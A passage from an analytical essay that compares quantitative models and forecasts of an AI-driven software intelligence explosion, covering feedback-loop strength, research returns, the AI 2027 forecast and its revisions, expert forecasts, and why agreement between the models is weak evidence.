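The limit on software is much more speculative. Forethought assumes that training the first such AI system takes about 10²⁸ operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore improve efficiency by four factors of ten, give or take two. Forethought then lists reasons why human learning is far from optimal. For example, the brain receives very little data for its size, and people spend only a small part of their lives studying AI. For these reasons, Forethought adds another four to ten factors of ten. It says this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

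As software approaches the limit, rα falls steadily to zero. With the middle values, the first doubling of software takes 11 days instead of three months, and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. But progress slows once rα drops below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the limit, after a gain of less than a hundredfold. If rα starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three quarters of the way.

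| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from software and compute together, about a tenfold rise in effective compute. Three years' progress from software alone is therefore a roughly thousandfold rise, all of it from better software. All four percentages assume that AI has already automated the research and that nobody slows it down for safety or legal reasons.

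Forethought also reports a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. This figure follows almost directly from the assumed distribution of rα, because progress accelerates when rα is above 1. The distribution is log-uniform between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. Its median of 1.2 comes from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, after upward and downward adjustments similar to Eth and Davidson's.

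The chance of ten years' progress depends more on the limit on improvement, since that much progress requires at least ten orders of magnitude. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance rises from 18% to 32%, mainly because Forethought starts that variant with higher returns and more room for improvement.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute is 1 in every run. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, 900 times as much labour would not quite double research effort. If λ is 0.6, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, below the bottom of Forethought's range, and further gains in AI labour would add almost nothing. The percentages therefore leave out one of the largest uncertainties about a software explosion.

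### Loops through chips and the wider economy

Forethought's model has a single feedback loop, while the network model in Davidson et al. has many, because progress in one research sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research in all of them. To find out whether the whole network accelerates, Davidson and colleagues measure how strongly each sector's rate of improvement responds to the level of every other sector.

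Suppose there are only two sectors, with these elasticities:

| | 1% better software | 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves faster by | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Hardware improves faster by | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Either sector alone would slow down, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, so they accelerate. The table's largest eigenvalue is 1.1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the table multiplies a set of gains without changing their proportions. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

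In this example the eigenvalue equals 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4). If better hardware stopped helping software research, one of the two 0.4s would become zero and the eigenvalue would fall to 0.7. A link in only one direction does not raise the eigenvalue, because a gain has to come back to the sector where it started.

The economic loop works the same way. Better AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI workers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop can also operate inside one company, with revenue in place of national output. In one version, a company sells a better model, uses the revenue to buy more training compute, and trains an even better model without improving its algorithms.

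The strength of this last loop is the percentage by which revenue rises when training compute rises by 1%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year and caused all of the revenue growth, the strength would be ln 3 / ln 15, or about 0.4. The true figure is probably lower, because hiring sales staff and customers' growing familiarity with AI also raise revenue. Most of the spending so far has also come from investors rather than customers. The loop is hardly visible yet in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

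In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise the results of putting estimates into the network model. If AI could do the same share of tasks in every sector, from chip research to the production of ordinary goods, growth would become explosive once that share reached 13%. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The last few percentage points have such a large effect because feedback of strength x multiplies steady growth by 1/(1−x). A strength of 0.5 doubles growth, and a strength of 1 makes steady growth impossible.

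Automating tasks in hardware research has several times the effect of automating tasks in final goods production, because the returns to hardware research have been unusually high. In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

These thresholds are low because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so the tasks that only people can do never cap output. If it were 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 13% of tasks would raise a sector's output by at most 32% (1/0.87²). Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The six-year simulation leaves the bottlenecks out. They call their result "a statement about possibility", and note that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades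 to reach the singularity.

### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's model and the six-year simulation both describe a future in which AI does all the software research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the software loop as it is today, by multiplying three quantities:

loop strength = r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of growth in efficiency)

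They set r to 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. For the last quantity, they compare models' ECI scores with their training compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in compute, where one unit is a 2.7-fold increase (a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by more than

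1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15%

A one-point gain takes about 15% more efficiency. When r is 1, effort has to grow as fast as efficiency, so each one-point gain must also raise effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

No study has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rough average. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

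ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

The strength of the loop is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points for the strength to reach 1.

The 9% estimate is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gain. The staff were also describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the gain and the 16 points do not quite match. A fourfold gain in researcher productivity also increases research effort less than fourfold if experimental compute stays the same.

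The assumption that r is 1 could be wrong in either direction. The next table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest published rates of efficiency growth. In the last column, labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort, as in Greenblatt's formula.

| Efficiency grows each year by a factor of | r | Loop strength if research effort rose fourfold | Loop strength if only labour productivity rose fourfold |
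|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.65 |

The loop is below the threshold in five of the six cases, but the exception uses the most recent estimate of efficiency growth and takes the staff survey at face value. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

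The calculation also leaves out the slower economic loops. If these loops added as much as 0.4, the total in the middle row would be just below 1 in the third column and about 0.7 in the fourth.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can obscure this rise. For example, if the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the gain over the last eight would be about 12% per point.

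In METR's more recent November pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. That would be a gain of more than 15% per point if Fable 5 scored less than about four points higher. But the trial measured labour on one task that suits AI well, so the gain in overall research effort would be smaller.

METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled, which is consistent with a loop still below the threshold. Feedback with a strength of 0.56 eventually makes efficiency grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback (1/(1−0.56)). The doubled pace is therefore good evidence that the loop has become substantial, but weak evidence that it could sustain itself without growing inputs.

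OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests AI labour has become much more valuable to its researchers, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. If efficiency gains have not sped up as well, r is below 1.

A second method in the paper uses spending instead of surveys. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. If each input's share of spending matches its contribution to research, as it does in a company that minimises its costs, each point raises research effort by that 15% to 30% multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI.

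To get 15% per point, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, or all of it at the lower figure. Experiments take a large share of these budgets, so even a company with no human researchers might only just reach the threshold when r is 1. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share. The trade-off figures are several years old and combine two separate studies, so this estimate is a reason for caution more than a firm limit.

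### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In the story, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

The forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario has two stages. The first extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon until it is long enough for an AI system to do a top programmer's work. The second estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI, then divides by the speed-up that AI would provide. For example, if people would need ten years and AI makes progress five times as fast, the milestone takes two years. The second stage relies less on estimates of r than Forethought's model does. By a rough calculation, Forethought gives about a 20% chance to an explosion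 faster than the AI 2027 team's median forecast.

In the first stage, the forecast gave part of its weight to steady exponential growth in the time horizon and part to super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

The writer titotal criticised this assumption in a June 2025 essay, pointing out that the super-exponential curve reaches infinity within a few years whatever horizon it starts from, so the measured horizon has little influence on the forecast. For example, the curve takes about 24 months to rise from a horizon of two hours to one working month. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter, about seven seconds, it takes only 17 months longer. With a constant doubling time of five months, the shorter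 starting horizon would add 50 months.

This objection weakens the case for the forecast's dates, but it doesn't show that the trend cannot be super-exponential. As Ord explains, a sufficiently reliable system would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must speed up at some point if AI becomes that reliable. It is uncertain when this speed-up would begin and how quickly it would happen.

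Later data have not settled the matter. The next table compares METR's measurements and the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra with two curves that both pass through the first and last of these data points. One curve has a constant doubling time of 3.9 months, while the other's doubling time starts at 4.6 months and falls by 10% with each doubling.

| Model | Measured horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
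|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 12 | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours | 40 | 40 |
| Prediction for September 2027 | | 330 | 1,250 |

Both curves fit the data to well within the measurement error. But by September 2027, the first predicts a horizon of about eight working weeks and the second about 31, and the second becomes infinite in early 2029. METR would need much longer tasks to tell them apart.

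Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are close to the scenario's path so far. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about three times as fast by January 2027. Records of code produced at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 imply a speed-up of about 1.7, and METR's October estimate would imply 2.7 if better algorithms caused all of the acceleration. These estimates provide little evidence about the scenario's later stages, which depend on AI systems that do research without people.

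In late 2025 the team, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the original forecast with a more detailed model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date for this was initially late 2029. Three months later he moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

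The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* made its forecast more than a year earlier, and the first reason it lists is the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which has a new set of tasks and a steeper recent trend. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again and added evidence on productivity and revenue, so the forecast now relies less on time horizons.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) respond to some headlines that presented these revisions as a retreat from the 2027 date. They say their estimates have shifted gradually. The scenario described one plausible path, and its dates never matched their median estimates. Still, a forecast that moves later and then earlier within about a year is not precise enough to confirm or refute a particular growth curve.

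The super-exponential assumption remains the most influential part of the newer model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's note describes this sensitivity as excessive and proposes a model with eight parameters. Fewer parameters make it easier to see which assumptions matter, but a simple model can leave out something important.

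### Forecasts by experts

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median estimate of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

These figures are much lower than Forethought's 57% chance of three years' progress in one year, but Forethought assumes that AI has already automated the research. If full automation were the only way to triple the pace, 20% would be consistent with Forethought's model and a 35% chance of automation by 2029, and the superforecasters' 8% with a 14% chance. The two groups may therefore disagree mainly about when automation will happen rather than what would follow.

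In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Combined with Forethought's 57%, that implies about a one-in-three chance that such a system will exist by then and that three years' progress will later occur within one year. Clark knows more than most forecasters about what AI companies are doing, but he has a stake in Anthropic's success. His forecast concerns automation, which could happen without any lasting acceleration.

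METR published its study before the speed-up it later found at Anthropic. A pace about 1.9 times that before October 2025 is a large step towards a tripling, and the top of METR's interval is 2.8. The same forecasters would probably give higher figures today. But METR measured the speed-up from one company's benchmark scores over a year, not from growth in effective compute across the field, and part of the increase came from causes other than AI.

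### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Several of these models give roughly even odds of a software explosion. Forethought's loop starts above the threshold in 58% of runs, and Tadepalli's two conditions both hold in 49%. Because the models share an equation and much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

| Model | Main source for the returns to research | Elasticity of substitution | Result |
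|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | computer vision, with adjustments | 1 | loop accelerates in 58% of runs |
| Davidson and colleagues | language models and older industries | 1 | singularity within six years in one simulation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | language models and staff numbers | not needed for an estimate of today's loop | loop strength about 0.56 |
| Tadepalli | language models, computer vision and staff numbers | 0 to 0.83 | both conditions hold in 49% of runs |

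The even odds follow almost directly from the estimates of r. If a modeller draws r from a range centred on 1 on a log scale, half of the draws will be above 1, however wide the range is. A result near 50% therefore mainly reflects the fact that nobody knows whether r is above or below 1.

The models also overlap in their data, since three of the four use Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models' training efficiency triples each year. If much of that gain came from larger scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, all three would overstate the returns on fixed compute. The effect could be large, because in Tadepalli's simulations an explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

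Averaging the models does not cancel the errors they share. Suppose each model's estimate of r has an error of about 50%, which combines a 40% error from shared data with a 30% error from the model's own choices (independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares). If all the errors were independent between models, averaging four models would reduce the error to 25%. With the shared part, it falls only to 43%, and adding a hundred more models of the same kind could not bring it below 40%.

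Some of the modellers also used one another's work. Forethought's evidence for the initial speed-up includes interviews and calculations by the AI 2027 team, so any agreement between the two forecasts comes partly from shared evidence. Halperin, Davidson and Houlden each worked on more than one of the papers.

All four models also assume that adding researchers keeps speeding up progress, however large the workforce gets. With λ = 0.6 and no other bottleneck, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and another millionfold increase multiplies the pace by about 4,000 again. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because research can only go faster if people can divide it into separate useful tasks and combine the results. On this view, automation would still probably produce a technological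 explosion, but a singularity could come later than the standard models imply.

None of the four includes a minimum generation time either, and Ord shows that any fixed minimum rules out a singularity. This omission matters most for the six-year result, which concerns the date at which output becomes infinite. It matters less for Forethought's results, which concern a finite amount of progress. Adding the time needed to retrain models changes the chance of three years' progress in one year by only about a percentage point.
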